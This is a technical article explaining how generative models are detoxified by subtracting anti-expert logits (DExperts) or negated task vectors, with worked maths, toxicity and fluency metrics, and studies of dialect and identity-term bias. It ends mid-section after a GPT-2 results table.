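# Steering generative models with experts, anti-experts and negated task vectors

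## What is subtracted, where, and how the side effects are measured

Steering by subtraction is a family of techniques for changing the behavior of a generative model, which is a program trained on many examples to produce text, images or actions. If the model sometimes writes insults, an engineer trains a second version that writes more of them, works out how it differs from the first, and pushes the first the opposite way. The engineer can adjust the scores the model computes each time it picks a next word, or edit the model's weights (its internal numbers) once, before anyone uses it. *DExperts* (Liu, Sap and colleagues, 2021) subtracted scores, while *Editing Models with Task Arithmetic* (Ilharco, Ribeiro and colleagues, 2022) subtracted weights. Both papers used versions of GPT-2, a language model that OpenAI released in 2019 and that is far smaller than the models of 2026.

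### From scores to words

A language model writes one token at a time. A token is a word or a fragment of one, and the model chooses from a fixed vocabulary of tens of thousands of them or more. Given the text so far, it computes one raw score per token. These scores are the logits. A single logit means nothing by itself; only the gaps between logits count. A function with the name softmax turns them into probabilities by raising the number e (about 2.718) to the power of each logit and dividing by the total:

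p(token i) = exp(zᵢ) / Σⱼ exp(zⱼ)

Here zᵢ is the logit of token i, and the sum runs over the whole vocabulary. The program draws one token at random with these probabilities, appends it to the text and repeats the calculation.

A simplified model has three tokens with which to continue "My neighbour is an": "idiot" with a logit of 2, "engineer" with 1 and "artist" with 0. Softmax gives them probabilities of 67%, 24% and 9%. Subtracting 2 from the logit of "idiot" changes these to 21%, 58% and 21%. Subtracting from a token's logit divides its odds, here by e², or about 7.4. The lost probability goes to the other tokens in proportion to what they already had. The subtraction therefore suppresses a word without helping to find a good replacement, so the text gets worse if the remaining candidates are poor.

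Few systems sample from the whole vocabulary, because most of it is a long tail of tokens that are each very improbable but together come up often enough to derail a text. Holtzman, Buys and colleagues (2019), in *The Curious Case of Neural Text Degeneration*, proposed nucleus sampling, which samples only from the smallest set of tokens whose probabilities add up to a chosen share, such as 90%. (Top-k sampling keeps a fixed number of tokens instead.) The tail is a particular hazard for steering. Subtraction can greatly boost a nonsensical token merely because the subtracted model scored it even lower than the original model did. Steering methods therefore often add a plausibility cutoff, which admits only tokens to which the original model already gives a fair probability.

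### What fine-tuning changes

A model computes its logits through a long chain of multiplications and additions, and the numbers it multiplies by are its weights. GPT-2 Large has 774 million of them. During training, a program compares the model's predicted probabilities with the token that actually came next and adjusts the weights slightly to make that token more probable. Fine-tuning continues this process on a smaller, chosen collection of text. It changes the values of the weights but not their number or arrangement, so one can compare a fine-tuned model with its original weight by weight or, for any given text, logit by logit.

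The base model is the model whose behaviour is to change. An anti-expert is a model fine-tuned on examples of the unwanted behaviour, and an expert is one fine-tuned on examples of the wanted behaviour. Liu and colleagues justify using an anti-expert by arguing that fine-tuning the base model on good examples can only steer it towards an attribute, never away from one.

The difference between two models contains everything that fine-tuning changed. An anti-expert trained on abusive online comments learns abuse, but also slang, short sentences and the topics people quarrel about, so subtracting it removes some of those too. Liu and colleagues address this by adding an expert trained on harmless comments from the same source, so that whatever the two sets of comments share roughly cancels. Ilharco and colleagues subtract the difference between the anti-expert and the model it was fine-tuned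 from, without adding an expert. How cleanly the training data isolate the behaviour plausibly explains a good part of the side effects in this field.

### At every token, or once

In a logit contrast, the base model, the expert and the anti-expert all process the same text at every step. The program subtracts the anti-expert's logits from the expert's, multiplies the difference by the steering strength, and adds the result to the base model's logits. *Beyond Tokens* (Wang, Xu and colleagues, 2026), a survey of ways to turn model scores into text, classifies this method as a form of contrastive decoding, a family of methods that all use a difference between two sets of logits.

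The method keeps extra models in memory and slows generation. On one graphics card, Liu and colleagues needed 0.094 seconds to generate a 20-token continuation with the base model alone, 0.186 seconds with small helper models, and 0.334 seconds with helpers as large as the base model. The method needs only the base model's output scores, so it can work on a model whose owner reveals those scores but keeps the weights private. The helpers can be much smaller than the base model, provided they share its vocabulary. An operator can change the steering strength from one request to the next.

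To negate a task vector, the engineer subtracts the base model's weights from the anti-expert's to get the vector, multiplies it by a steering strength, and subtracts the result from the base model's weights. This produces a single model of the original size, which runs at the original speed and needs no extra memory. The method requires access to the weights, and the task vector must come from a model of the same architecture. Its effects are also harder to predict than those of a logit contrast, where the formula determines how far each token's probability moves at each step. A changed weight affects everything the model computes afterwards, so the engineer has to try several strengths and test the results.

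### Counting toxic outputs

Much of the evidence on toxicity comes from Perspective API, a free service from the Google subsidiary Jigsaw that scores the toxicity of short texts from 0 to 1. The usual procedure goes back to *RealToxicityPrompts* (2020), a collection of sentence openings. The model continues each opening 25 times. Toxicity probability is the chance that at least one of the 25 continuations scores 0.5 or more. Expected maximum toxicity is the highest score among the 25 continuations, averaged over all openings.

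Toxicity probability and expected maximum toxicity are easy to confuse with the toxic fraction, the share of all continuations that count as toxic, which *On the Challenges of Using Black-Box APIs for Toxicity Evaluation in Research* (2023) lists separately. If each continuation had an independent 3% chance of being toxic, the toxic fraction would be 3%, but the toxicity probability over 25 samples would be 53%. Toxicity probability and expected maximum toxicity also rise with the number of samples, as *Aya Model* (2024) cautions, so figures based on 25 samples are not comparable with figures based on 10.

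Hartmann, Tonneau and colleagues (2026), in *Bye Bye PERSPECTIVE API*, point out that a Perspective score of 0.5 corresponds to no fixed amount of harm, and that Jigsaw retrained the scoring model without announcing it. When researchers rescored the *RealToxicityPrompts* openings with a later version, about 10,000 went from toxic to non-toxic and 232 went the other way. In Jigsaw's own early tests, "I am a gay man" scored as toxic, so a steered model could improve its result by avoiding any mention of groups such as gay men. The service shuts down on 31 December 2026, according to Jigsaw's *Sunset Announcement and Transition Period*, and after that nobody can repeat the old measurements. Comparisons within one paper, where the same version scored every method, are safer than comparisons between papers.

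### Fluency, variety and general ability

Output perplexity measures how surprising the steered text is to another language model, often a larger one. For a text of T tokens, w₁ to w_T, it is

perplexity = exp( −(1/T) Σₜ log p(wₜ | w₁ … wₜ₋₁) )

A perplexity of 20 means that the scoring model was, on average, as uncertain about the next token as if 20 tokens were equally likely. Researchers commonly treat lower perplexity as a sign of more fluent text.

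That reading fails on repetitive text. In *On The Effectiveness-Fluency Trade-Off In LLM Conditioning*, Macocco, Rodríguez and colleagues (2026) print two outputs with their perplexities. One repeats "Carrots are carrot" and scores 4.29. The other begins "Once, in a land of eternal twilight, a young rabbit" and is a good opening for a story, but it scores 17.47, about four times worse. Holtzman and colleagues found that a phrase becomes more probable each time it recurs, so a text stuck in a loop is very easy to predict. In the example from *Learning to Break the Loop* (2022), after "I love oranges" has appeared, a model gives "oranges" a higher probability the next time it reaches "I love". Plain, dull sentences also score well. Holtzman and colleagues concluded that good text should have a perplexity close to that of human writing, not the lowest possible one.

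Perplexity also depends on length and punctuation. In *Perplexity by PLM Is Unreliable for Evaluating Text Quality*, Wang, Deng and colleagues (2022) scored sentences from well-edited Wikipedia articles and found that perplexity varied wildly for those shorter than about 25 tokens. Many steering experiments score 20-token continuations. In the same study, deleting only the final punctuation mark raised the average perplexity from 169 to 280.

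Across the steering methods that Macocco and colleagues compared, perplexity had a rank correlation of zero with fluency as judged by a large language model. The type-token ratio, the number of different words divided by the total number of words, had a correlation of 0.81. They tested prompting, fine-tuning and changes to a model's internal activations, so these figures may not apply to logit contrasts or negation. They also doubt that such a crude ratio would detect damage subtler than repetition.

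Distinct n-grams extend the same idea to sequences of words. Dist-1 is the number of different words in a text divided by its length. Dist-2 does the same for pairs of neighbouring words, and Dist-3 for triples. "Carrots are orange" repeated four times has twelve words but only three different ones, so its Dist-1 is 0.25. Liu and colleagues count across all 25 continuations of a prompt, so the score also drops when a model keeps giving nearly the same answer. The weakness is the opposite of perplexity's, because a string of unrelated words gets a perfect score. Using the two measures together helps, and *On the Importance and Evaluation of Narrativity in Natural Language AI Explanations* (2026) combines them by dividing the square of Dist-2 by the logarithm of perplexity. Fluent, varied nonsense about the wrong subject would still score well on this combined measure.

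Corpus perplexity uses the same formula as output perplexity, but the edited model scores a fixed body of ordinary human writing, such as the Wikipedia articles in WikiText-103. A rise means that the edit has damaged the model's general language ability. Corpus perplexity does not assess the text that the edited model generates, and its values are not comparable with output perplexities, although papers often call both "perplexity".

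Corpus perplexity is an average, so it can also hide a small but serious loss. A model could give the right token a probability of 99.9% at 999 positions and 0.1% at the one position that determines the answer, and its perplexity over those thousand tokens would be 1.008, where 1 is perfect. Veličković, Barbero and colleagues (*Perplexity Cannot Always Tell Right from Wrong*, 2026) proved a general version of this for a wide class of transformers, the design behind most current language models. If such a model copies one sufficiently long sequence correctly and with high confidence, there must be another sequence that it gets wrong at very low perplexity.

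Researchers therefore use control tasks, which test abilities that the edit should leave alone. When Ilharco and colleagues made an image classifier worse at a task such as recognising traffic signs, they checked its accuracy on ImageNet, a general test of naming what a photograph shows. Control tasks detect damage only to the abilities they test. Macocco and colleagues add that MMLU, a multiple-choice knowledge exam often used as a control task, cannot detect a change in how a model writes.

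### Faithful, factual, or the same in meaning

None of these measures checks whether a text is correct, which depends on what it should agree with. Faithfulness is agreement with a source that the model received, such as an article to summarise, and factuality is agreement with the world. In *The Labeling Problem in Hallucination Detection Benchmarks*, Valjakka, Mylläri and colleagues (2026) define an answer as unfaithful if it contains any claim that the reference does not support, and as factually incorrect if a claim contradicts the reference or is specific and untrue.

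*A comprehensive taxonomy of hallucinations in Large Language Models* (2025) uses the example of an article reporting that the US drug regulator approved the first Ebola vaccine in 2019. A summary saying that the regulator rejected the vaccine is both unfaithful to the article and false. A summary that reports the approval correctly but adds that scientists first identified Ebola in 1976 is factual, but it is unfaithful if the article never mentions this. If the article misprinted the year of approval as 2009, a summary that repeated the error would be faithful but false.

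Papers often call both failures "hallucination", which causes problems. When Valjakka and colleagues compared automatic labels with human judgements of 900 answers, the labelling methods that in effect tested for faithfulness erred mostly by flagging factually correct answers. *HalluLens* (2025) reserves "hallucination" for inconsistency with the user's input or the training data, so a false answer may not count as hallucination, for example if the facts have changed since training.

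Rewriting a text in another style is more demanding because the new version has to keep the original's content. In an early trial by Liu and colleagues, a system steered towards positive language received "Great food but horrible staff and very very rude workers!" and returned "A very nice restaurant", which is fluent and positive but omits the complaint. Even "The food was great" would fail as a rewrite, although it is entirely faithful in the sense that the source supports every word. Faithfulness scores fall when a text adds or distorts something, but not when it leaves something out, so a system can achieve perfect faithfulness by copying a sentence or two from its source. The degree to which it copies is its extractiveness, and a gain in faithfulness is hard to interpret without measuring it.

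## DExperts: detoxifying GPT-2 while it writes

A list of banned words can stop a model from printing slurs, but much harmful text contains no banned words. Liu and colleagues introduce DExperts (short for decoding-time experts) with the unfinished sentence "When she rejected his advance, he grabbed". The next word could be "her", which suggests an assault, or "his", which could begin something harmless like "his coat". Banning the word "her" isn't feasible, but a model fine-tuned on toxic comments gives it more weight than "his" here. A logit contrast can use that difference because all its models process the whole text so far before they score the next token.

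### From logits to ratios

At each step the base model produces the logits z, the expert z⁺ and the anti-expert z⁻. DExperts draws the next token from

P̃ = softmax( z + α(z⁺ − z⁻) )

where α is the steering strength. With α = 0 the base model writes as before.

The formula is easier to interpret as a product. Because softmax divides by the same total for every token, the logit of token i equals log Pᵢ + c, where c does not depend on i. The expert and the anti-expert have constants of their own. Substituting all three gives

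exp( zᵢ + α(zᵢ⁺ − zᵢ⁻) ) = K × Pᵢ × (Pᵢ⁺ / Pᵢ⁻)^α

and K, which collects the constants, cancels when softmax divides by the new total. That leaves

P̃ᵢ ∝ Pᵢ × (Pᵢ⁺ / Pᵢ⁻)^α

DExperts multiplies each token's base probability by a factor that depends only on how the expert and the anti-expert differ. If both give a token the same probability, the factor is 1 at any steering strength. This is why the steering neither favors nor suppresses the slang and short sentences that toxic and harmless comments share.

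Suppose the text so far is "The new manager is" and only three words can follow.

| Next word | Base | Expert | Anti-expert | Expert ÷ anti-expert | Result, α = 1 | Result, α = 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| useless | 50% | 20% | 60% | 0.33 | 13.7% | 2.3% |
| friendly | 30% | 50% | 20% | 2.5 | 61.6% | 78.8% |
| young | 20% | 30% | 20% | 1.5 | 24.7% | 18.9% |

For α = 1, the products are 0.5 × 0.33 = 0.167, 0.3 × 2.5 = 0.75 and 0.2 × 1.5 = 0.3. Dividing each by their sum, 1.217, gives the probabilities in the table. For α = 2, the ratios are squared. The insult nearly disappears, as intended, but "young", which gained at α = 1, falls below its original 20%, even though the expert gives it a higher probability than the anti-expert does. Strong steering concentrates probability on the token with the highest ratio, even at the expense of other harmless tokens.

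### Why the base model picks the candidates first

The vocabulary also contains tokens that make no sense here, such as "teaspoon". Suppose the base model gives it a probability of 0.001%, the expert 0.003% and the anti-expert 0.000003%. All three probabilities are tiny, but the expert's is 1,000 times the anti-expert's. At α = 1, "teaspoon" ends up with a probability of 0.8%. At α = 2, the ratio is squared to a million, and "teaspoon" follows "The new manager is" about 81% of the time.

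Liu and colleagues prevent this by removing unlikely candidates before they steer. They keep the base model's 90% nucleus and set every other logit to minus infinity, then add the contrast and sample from what is left. The three ordinary words remain, and "teaspoon" cannot be sampled at any steering strength.

A year later, *Contrastive Decoding* (Li, Holtzman and colleagues, 2022) proposed a different cutoff for a related method that uses no fine-tuned helpers. The method scores each token by its log probability under a large model minus its log probability under a small model of the same family, on the theory that small models repeat themselves and drift off topic even more than large ones do. This score can be too high for very unlikely tokens. In the paper's example, "NetMessage" had a probability of 3 × 10⁻⁹ under the large model and 8 × 10⁻¹⁴ under the small one, which gave it the highest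 score of any token. The score can also be too low for obvious tokens. After "unic", both models give "orn" a probability of about 99%, so it scores almost zero. DExperts is less prone to this second problem because it still multiplies by the base model's probability.

Li and colleagues admit a token only if its probability is at least a tenth of the most probable token's. The result can differ a good deal from a nucleus. If one token has 50% and fifty others have 1% each, a 90% nucleus keeps the 50% token and forty of the others, while the one-tenth rule requires at least 5% and keeps only the 50% token. This is a sensible way to avoid nonsense, but if the remaining token is an insult, steering cannot replace it. When a hundred tokens have 1% each, the one-tenth rule keeps them all, while the nucleus drops ten of them arbitrarily. If the base model gives an insult 95%, both rules leave it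 as the only candidate, so steering cannot remove it.

### The experiment and its rivals

The base model was GPT-2 Large. Liu and colleagues made the experts and anti-experts by fine-tuning GPT-2 in three sizes, with 124, 355 and 774 million parameters. The training data came from a public competition run by Jigsaw, in which several people had labelled each online comment. They trained the anti-experts on the about 160,000 comments that at least half of the annotators had called toxic, and the experts on the 1.4 million that no annotator had called toxic. They left out the comments in between. The steering strength was 2.0.

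The test used a random sample of 10,000 non-toxic prompts from *RealToxicityPrompts*, because a user who types something harmless wouldn't expect an insult. For each prompt, every method generated 25 continuations of up to 20 tokens. Perspective API scored their toxicity, and the larger GPT-2 XL computed their perplexity.

Liu and colleagues compared DExperts with three earlier methods. One of them, PPLM, comes from *Plug and Play Language Models* (Dathathri, Madotto and colleagues, 2019). It attaches a small classifier to the model's hidden activations, the intermediate numbers between the input and the logits. At each token, PPLM shifts the activations in a direction that makes the classifier detect less toxicity, then computes the logits again. The language model needs no further training. Liu and colleagues repeated the shift ten times per token, which is extremely slow, so they tested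 PPLM on only 1,000 of the openings.

*GeDi* (2020) is the method most similar to DExperts. It uses a second language model trained to write text that fits a given label, here "toxic" or "non-toxic". GeDi computes each candidate token's probability under both labels, then uses Bayes' rule to find the probability that the text with this token added is non-toxic. It raises that probability to a chosen power and multiplies the base model's probability for the token by the result. For a single token and two equally likely labels, the probability of being non-toxic would be P⁺ / (P⁺ + P⁻), which cannot exceed 1, whereas the ratio in DExperts has no upper limit. GeDi also differs in training, since its second model learns to classify texts as well as to predict the next token.

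Domain-adaptive pretraining (DAPT) is a baseline in which the base model is trained further on clean text and then used directly, without steering. To get the clean text, Liu and colleagues scored a large web corpus with Perspective and kept the least toxic 2%, about 63 million tokens.

| Method | Expected maximum toxicity | Toxicity probability | Output perplexity | Dist-3 | Seconds per continuation |
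|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 Large | 0.527 | 0.520 | 25.45 | 0.85 | 0.094 |
| PPLM | 0.520 | 0.518 | 32.58 | 0.86 | 25.39 |
| Expert alone | 0.485 | 0.464 | 40.61 | 0.86 | not reported |
| DAPT | 0.428 | 0.360 | 31.21 | 0.84 | 0.094 |
| GeDi | 0.363 | 0.217 | 60.03 | 0.83 | 0.276 |
| Anti-expert alone | 0.352 | 0.191 | 52.02 | 0.73 | 0.248 |
| DExperts, small helpers | 0.302 | 0.118 | 38.20 | 0.83 | 0.186 |
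| DExperts, medium helpers | 0.307 | 0.125 | 32.51 | 0.84 | 0.240 |
| DExperts, large helpers | 0.314 | 0.128 | 32.41 | 0.84 | 0.334 |

With large helpers, the toxicity probability fell by three quarters, from 0.520 to 0.128, while output perplexity rose by 27% and variety hardly changed. If every continuation carried the same independent risk, these probabilities would mean that about 2.9% of GPT-2's individual continuations were toxic before steering and 0.5% after. DAPT had slightly lower perplexity than DExperts but removed far less toxicity. GeDi came closer to DExperts on toxicity, but its perplexity was nearly twice as high.

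The expert alone reduced toxicity surprisingly little, even though nobody had marked any of its 1.4 million training comments as toxic. It began as a copy of GPT-2 and kept most of what GPT-2 had learned, including toxic language. Its perplexity also rose, plausibly because it wrote in the style of online comments. Pairing it with an anti-expert lowered the probability of toxicity from 0.464 to 0.128 and made the text more fluent.

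The small helpers removed the most toxicity and took the least time, but perplexity was higher. The medium ones matched the large ones on almost every measure and took 28% less time. They were also faster than GeDi, whose guiding model is the same size. With large helpers, DExperts takes 3.6 times as long as the base model alone, and later researchers have looked for ways to reduce this time.

Human raters also found DExperts less toxic, but the effect looks much smaller. Liu and colleagues had three crowdworkers judge each of 960 pairs of continuations, one from DExperts and the other from GPT-2, PPLM, DAPT or GeDi. The crowdworkers rated DExperts less toxic more often than each of the others. The margin over GPT-2 was only 10%, and they rated the two equally fluent. This is consistent with the automatic scores, because toxicity probability depends on the worst of 25 continuations, while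 the crowdworkers compared individual continuations, most of which were harmless whichever model wrote them.

The retraining of Perspective affected these results too. In 2020 the service gave "Are you developing an IoT product" a toxicity score of 0.78 and the opening of an article about Semen Padang, an Indonesian football club, 0.87. By 2023 these scores had dropped to 0.02 and 0.01. *On the Challenges of Using Black-Box APIs for Toxicity Evaluation in Research* also rescored the original continuations from DExperts and competing methods. DAPT did better relative to the others than it had at publication, while most of the other methods, including DExperts, kept their relative positions. The ranking in the table therefore seems more trustworthy than any single figure in it.

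### Subtracting without an expert

Harmless examples of the right kind are not always available, so Liu and colleagues also tried an anti-expert alone. They put the base model in the expert's place, which turns the formula into

P̃ = softmax( (1 + α)z − αz⁻ )

or, as a product, P^(1+α) / (P⁻)^α. At α = 2 this is the cube of the base probability divided by the square of the anti-expert's. In the example of the new manager, "useless" falls from 50% to 28%, compared with 2.3% when the expert takes part.

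The anti-expert alone reduced the toxicity probability to 0.191, lower than any of the earlier methods, but the quality of the output suffered much more. Perplexity doubled to 52.02, and Dist-3, the share of different three-word sequences, fell from 0.85 to 0.73. Liu and colleagues suspect that the base model and the anti-expert make a less effective contrast than an expert and an anti-expert. Without an expert to cancel out what online comments have in common, the doubled subtraction pushes the text away from ordinary conversational language as well as from insults.

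Cubing the base probabilities may explain part of the lost variety. Where the anti-expert gives all the candidates the same probability, dividing by it changes nothing, leaving only the cubing. Base probabilities of 50%, 30% and 20% then become 78%, 17% and 5%, so the model picks its most likely word far more often. But cubing alone would make the text more predictable. The higher perplexity must come from elsewhere, most likely from places where the subtraction promotes an odd word that the base model gave very little probability.

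### Few examples, and a model behind an interface

A company may have its own definition of abuse and only a few hundred examples of it. To test whether that is enough, Liu and colleagues trained experts and anti-experts on five amounts of text, from about 41,000 tokens to 10 million. The smallest amount is about 650 comments, less than 0.4% of the full toxic collection, and fine-tuning on it took about three minutes on one graphics card. On a sample of 1,000 openings, the models trained on this amount reduced toxicity to about the level of GeDi, and more data helped further.

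DExperts also steered GPT-3 Ada, which OpenAI offered through an online interface without releasing its weights. For each token, the interface returned log probabilities for only the 100 most probable candidates, which acted as a plausibility cutoff. The program applied the contrast to those 100 and sampled from them. The toxicity probability fell from 0.515 to 0.111, about as much as for GPT-2, even though the expert and anti-expert were still fine-tuned versions of GPT-2. The GPT-3 results cover only toxicity, so the effect on fluency is unknown.

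Since 2021, researchers have tried DExperts on newer language models and on conversations in which the answer has to agree with a document.

### Why less negative does not mean positive

Toxicity is an unusually convenient target because almost anything that is not toxic will do. Sentiment is harder. Liu and colleagues trained one model on about 5,000 positive movie reviews and another on about 4,700 negative ones. Either could serve as the expert, with the other as the anti-expert, so they steered towards positive text with α = 3.2 and towards negative text with α = −3.2. (Anyone who reverses the sign in the detoxification setup gets a generator of abuse, a risk that they acknowledge.)

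The DExperts paper grouped its test openings by how GPT-2 continued them. An automatic classifier rated about half of GPT-2's 25 continuations positive for neutral openings and none positive for negative openings. Steering toward positive text with both an expert and an anti-expert raised the positive share to 94% on neutral openings and 36% on negative ones. With only the negative anti-expert, the shares were 61% and 4%. The anti-expert-only test used a weaker setting, α = 2.0, which may account for some of the difference.

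A small example shows the cause of the rest. Suppose that after "The soup was", the base model gives "bland" 60%, "orange" 30% and "delicious" 10%, while the negative anti-expert gives them 80%, 15% and 5%. The base model's probabilities for "orange" and "delicious" are both twice the anti-expert's, so contrasting the two models raises the neutral word and the positive word by the same factor. At α = 2, the result is 17% for "bland", 62% for "orange" and 21% for "delicious". Adding a positive expert that gives the words 10%, 20% and 70% raises "delicious" to 97%. After openings that GPT-2 always continued negatively, positive words are unlikely to begin with, and many of them probably never pass the cutoff.

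The positive expert alone did even better on the negative openings, with 44% positive continuations, but its output perplexity was 64.32, compared with 45.83 for DExperts and 29.28 for GPT-2. It was trained on movie reviews and tended to write about movies whatever the subject. The negative model was also trained on movie reviews, so subtracting it removed much of this bias.

DExperts was better at making text negative than positive. After positive openings, 64% of its continuations were negative, but after negative openings only 36% were positive. Liu and colleagues suggest that turning a positive text negative is easier than the reverse, although readers may find the negative turn unexpected.

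### Changing a sentence while keeping its meaning

In a first trial of rewriting, Liu and colleagues replaced the base model with BART, a model trained to reconstruct damaged sentences, and steered it with the same sentiment models. "I love cats and seeing them play with yarn" became "I love cats and seeing them play with rotten cereal". A sentence praising oat milk as tasty and good for the environment became one describing it as toxic and bad for the environment. The restaurant review whose complaint about rude staff was removed also came from this trial.

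The setup makes such failures likely. BART processed the original sentence, but the expert and anti-expert processed only the words written so far. They could raise the probability of negative words but had no information about what the sentence was supposed to say, and a strength of −4 allowed them to outweigh BART's predictions. The oat milk example is harder still because its content is an opinion, so no rewrite could make it negative and keep its meaning.

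Hallinan, Liu and colleagues (2022), in *Detoxifying Text with MaRCo*, addressed this by deciding where to intervene before deciding what to write. (MaRCo stands for "mask and replace with context".) They fine-tuned two copies of BART on Jigsaw's comments, one on a million harmless comments and one on 100,000 toxic ones. To rewrite a sentence, the program hides one token at a time and asks both copies what belongs in the gap. It measures their disagreement as

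d = ½ Σ P⁺ log(P⁺/P⁻) + ½ Σ P⁻ log(P⁻/P⁺)

with the sums running over the vocabulary. The value is zero if the two copies agree. For the expert and anti-expert in the example of the new manager, it would be 0.38. After dividing all the values by their average for the sentence, the program masks every token whose value exceeds a threshold.

It then writes the new sentence token by token with the logits z + α₁z⁺ − α₂z⁻. The unmodified BART processes the full original and tends to copy it. The two helpers process the masked version, so their predictions differ, and affect the output, mainly at the gaps. If their difference is too small to outweigh the higher score BART gives the original word, that word reappears, so masking a token by mistake often does no harm.

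The test sentences came from three collections, two of them mostly subtle slights without swear words. The average Perspective score fell from 0.272 to 0.141 on quotations from a blog about everyday discrimination, and from 0.578 to 0.277 on hate speech that annotators had written to fool a classifier. In pairwise comparisons with CondBERT and ParaGeDi, crowdworkers judged MaRCo's version less toxic about twice as often as the competitor's. Like MaRCo, CondBERT masks and replaces words, but it finds them with a list of weighted toxic words. ParaGeDi paraphrases the whole sentence, guided by a GeDi-like model.

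To measure how well the rewrites preserved meaning, Hallinan and colleagues used BERTScore, which compares a language model's internal representations of the words in two sentences. A value of 1 means the closest possible match. MaRCo scored between 0.936 and 0.954 on the three test sets, slightly below CondBERT and above ParaGeDi. These scores are only a rough measure of meaning. One original read "Ugh, I hate living here. There's so many black people around." MaRCo deleted the word "black". The new sentence is nearly identical and no longer racist, but it complains about crowding, which the writer had not done. ParaGeDi's version, "I've been living here for a long time", lost even more of the content.

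Hallinan and colleagues point out that BERTScore cannot distinguish toxic meaning from the meaning that should be preserved. If the whole point of a sentence is an insult, there may be little to preserve. MaRCo is better understood as a method for keeping the wording around the insult, which the first trial with DExperts had not managed to do.

### What the labels count as toxic

Human annotators labelled the comments used to train DExperts' expert and anti-expert, and Perspective scored its output for toxicity. Both tend to rate text as more toxic when it mentions minorities or uses a minority dialect.

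*Harm Is Behavioural, Moderation Is Lexical* (Sabadin, Harding and Kingston, 2026) reviews how this happens. In 2018, Dixon and colleagues showed that if identity terms such as "gay" appear disproportionately often in abusive training examples, a classifier learns to treat the word itself as a sign of abuse. In 2019, Sap and colleagues found that classifiers were up to twice as likely to label tweets offensive if they were in African American English. Annotators who knew a tweet's likely dialect were less likely to call it offensive, so part of the error comes from the human labels.

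The error could reach DExperts through the product formula. Suppose that after some phrase, "gay" is twice as probable in the toxic comments as in the harmless ones. The ratio of expert to anti-expert probability is then 0.5, and at α = 2 the word's weight falls to a quarter of its original value, whether or not the sentence is hostile. The expert and anti-expert do use context, which should help in clear cases, but they learned to do so from the same labels.

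Perspective would give the result a good score, since it makes similar mistakes. Hartmann and colleagues describe this kind of circularity, but they inaccurately describe DExperts as trained on Perspective's own labels. Its expert and anti-expert learned from human annotations, and only the DAPT baseline used text that Perspective had selected. A weaker version of the objection holds, because Jigsaw supplied both the comments and Perspective, and its notion of toxicity probably shaped both.

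Two studies from 2021 measured the damage for other detoxification methods. In *Detoxifying Language Models Risks Marginalizing Minority Voices*, Xu, Pathak and colleagues (2021) applied DAPT, PPLM, GeDi and a simple output filter to GPT-2 Medium, with training data from the same Jigsaw competition that DExperts drew on. They measured corpus perplexity on harmless tweets. PPLM raised it by a factor of 2.1 for tweets in white-aligned English and 4.3 for tweets that mentioned minorities. Before any detoxification, GPT-2's perplexity on African American English was already about three times as high as on the same content in white-aligned English, and this factor grew to almost 400 as they increased the strength of GeDi. The generated text also got worse. GeDi continued one opening in African American English, about a man disrespecting a woman, with "Mine uh unlimited number of vistors u".

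In *Challenges in Detoxifying Language Models* (2021), Welbl, Glaese and colleagues at DeepMind removed toxic documents from the training data of a 1.4-billion-parameter model, filtered its output, applied PPLM and combined these measures. Human raters confirmed that the interventions made the text less toxic. But after strong detoxification, most of the continuations that Perspective still scored as very likely toxic seemed harmless to the raters. With the strictest filtering of the training data, 30% of the continuations that scored above 0.5 contained the word "gay". The model also became worse at predicting text about women than text about men, although the original model predicted both equally well.

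Their results for dialects show that automatic scores can be misleading. The filtered model's toxicity probability, as measured by Perspective, was 0.22 when openings came from tweets in African American English and 0.14 when they came from tweets in white-aligned English. Human raters found similar, very low toxicity for both, so at least part of the apparent difference came from Perspective itself.

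Neither study tested DExperts, but it probably has the same bias. Xu and colleagues argue that the bias comes from the labelled data rather than any particular technique, and they found it in every method they tried, including the closely related GeDi. The size of the effect in DExperts is unknown, since GeDi also did far more general damage to fluency than DExperts did.

Liu and colleagues acknowledge that toxicity classifiers overestimate the toxicity of text by or about minorities, and warn that this could defeat the aim of inclusive conversation. They cite their human ratings as a remedy and hope that future systems will adapt to individual users, for example in how they treat slurs that a group has reclaimed. The ratings show that DExperts did more than learn to score well on Perspective, but they do not show whether it avoids mentioning certain people or using certain dialects, because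 the crowdworkers judged only toxicity, fluency and relevance.

The problem also affects newer methods. Developers now commonly adjust chat models using reward models, which score answers by how well people would like them. *Rejected Dialects* (Mire, Aysola and colleagues, 2025) tested 17 reward models and found that their agreement with human preferences fell by 4 percentage points on average when a rule-based program had translated the texts into African American Language. For the question "What is my partner's iPhone PIN?", one model scored a refusal higher, but when the question was in African American Language, it scored the answer "1234" higher. The evidence that reward models penalise the dialect itself is more mixed. All 17 scored the machine-translated answers lower, but on pairs that people had written, only six scored the mainstream version higher.

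An engineer today might well use a moderation system to label training data for an anti-expert. Sabadin and colleagues tested whether five open moderation systems could separate hateful sentences from harmless ones that share the same words, in eleven languages. In 51 of the 55 pairings of system and language, the system did worse than an individual native speaker. The more capable systems did better in nine of the languages but stayed close to chance in Arabic and in Hindi written with Latin letters.

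## Task-vector negation: detoxifying GPT-2 by changing its weights

Ilharco and colleagues use an anti-expert only once, to compute a change to the base model's weights, whereas DExperts runs its helper models at every token.

### A step past the base model

Let θ be the list of all the base model's weights, and θ⁻ the same list after fine-tuning on the unwanted behaviour. The task vector is

τ = θ⁻ − θ

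and negation produces the edited weights

θ_new = θ − λτ

where λ is the steering strength.

Suppose a model has only two weights, and the logit it gives to an insult is their product. The base weights are 1 and 2, so the logit is 2. Fine-tuning on abuse changes the weights to 1.4 and 2.5, which raises the logit to 3.5. The task vector is (0.4, 0.5), and negation with λ = 1 gives

(1, 2) − 1 × (0.4, 0.5) = (0.6, 1.5)

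and a logit of 0.9.

On the straight line through the two models, the anti-expert lies at λ = −1 and the base model at λ = 0. Values in between blend the two. Positive values go past the base model, to weights that neither training run produced, where the behaviour may not keep weakening. In the example, the insult's logit falls until λ = 3.25 and then rises again. At λ = 8 it is 4.4, higher than the anti-expert's.

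### From toxic comments to an edited GPT-2

To make the anti-expert, Ilharco and colleagues fine-tuned GPT-2 on Civil Comments, a public collection of online comments with toxicity scores. They made five passes over only the comments that scored above 0.8. After subtracting the base weights, they chose the strength λ using data held out from training. They tried eleven values from 0 to 1 and kept the largest that left corpus perplexity on WikiText-103 within 0.5 points of the base model's.

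Each model then wrote 1,000 continuations of the phrase "I don't care if this is controversial", which invites trouble. An open-source classifier named Detoxify scored them. The results for GPT-2 Large were:

| Model | Toxic outputs | Average toxicity score | Corpus perplexity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Base model | 4.8% | 0.06 | 16.4 |
| Anti-expert | 57% | 0.56 | 16.6 |
| Negated task vector | 0.8% | 0.01 | 16.9 |
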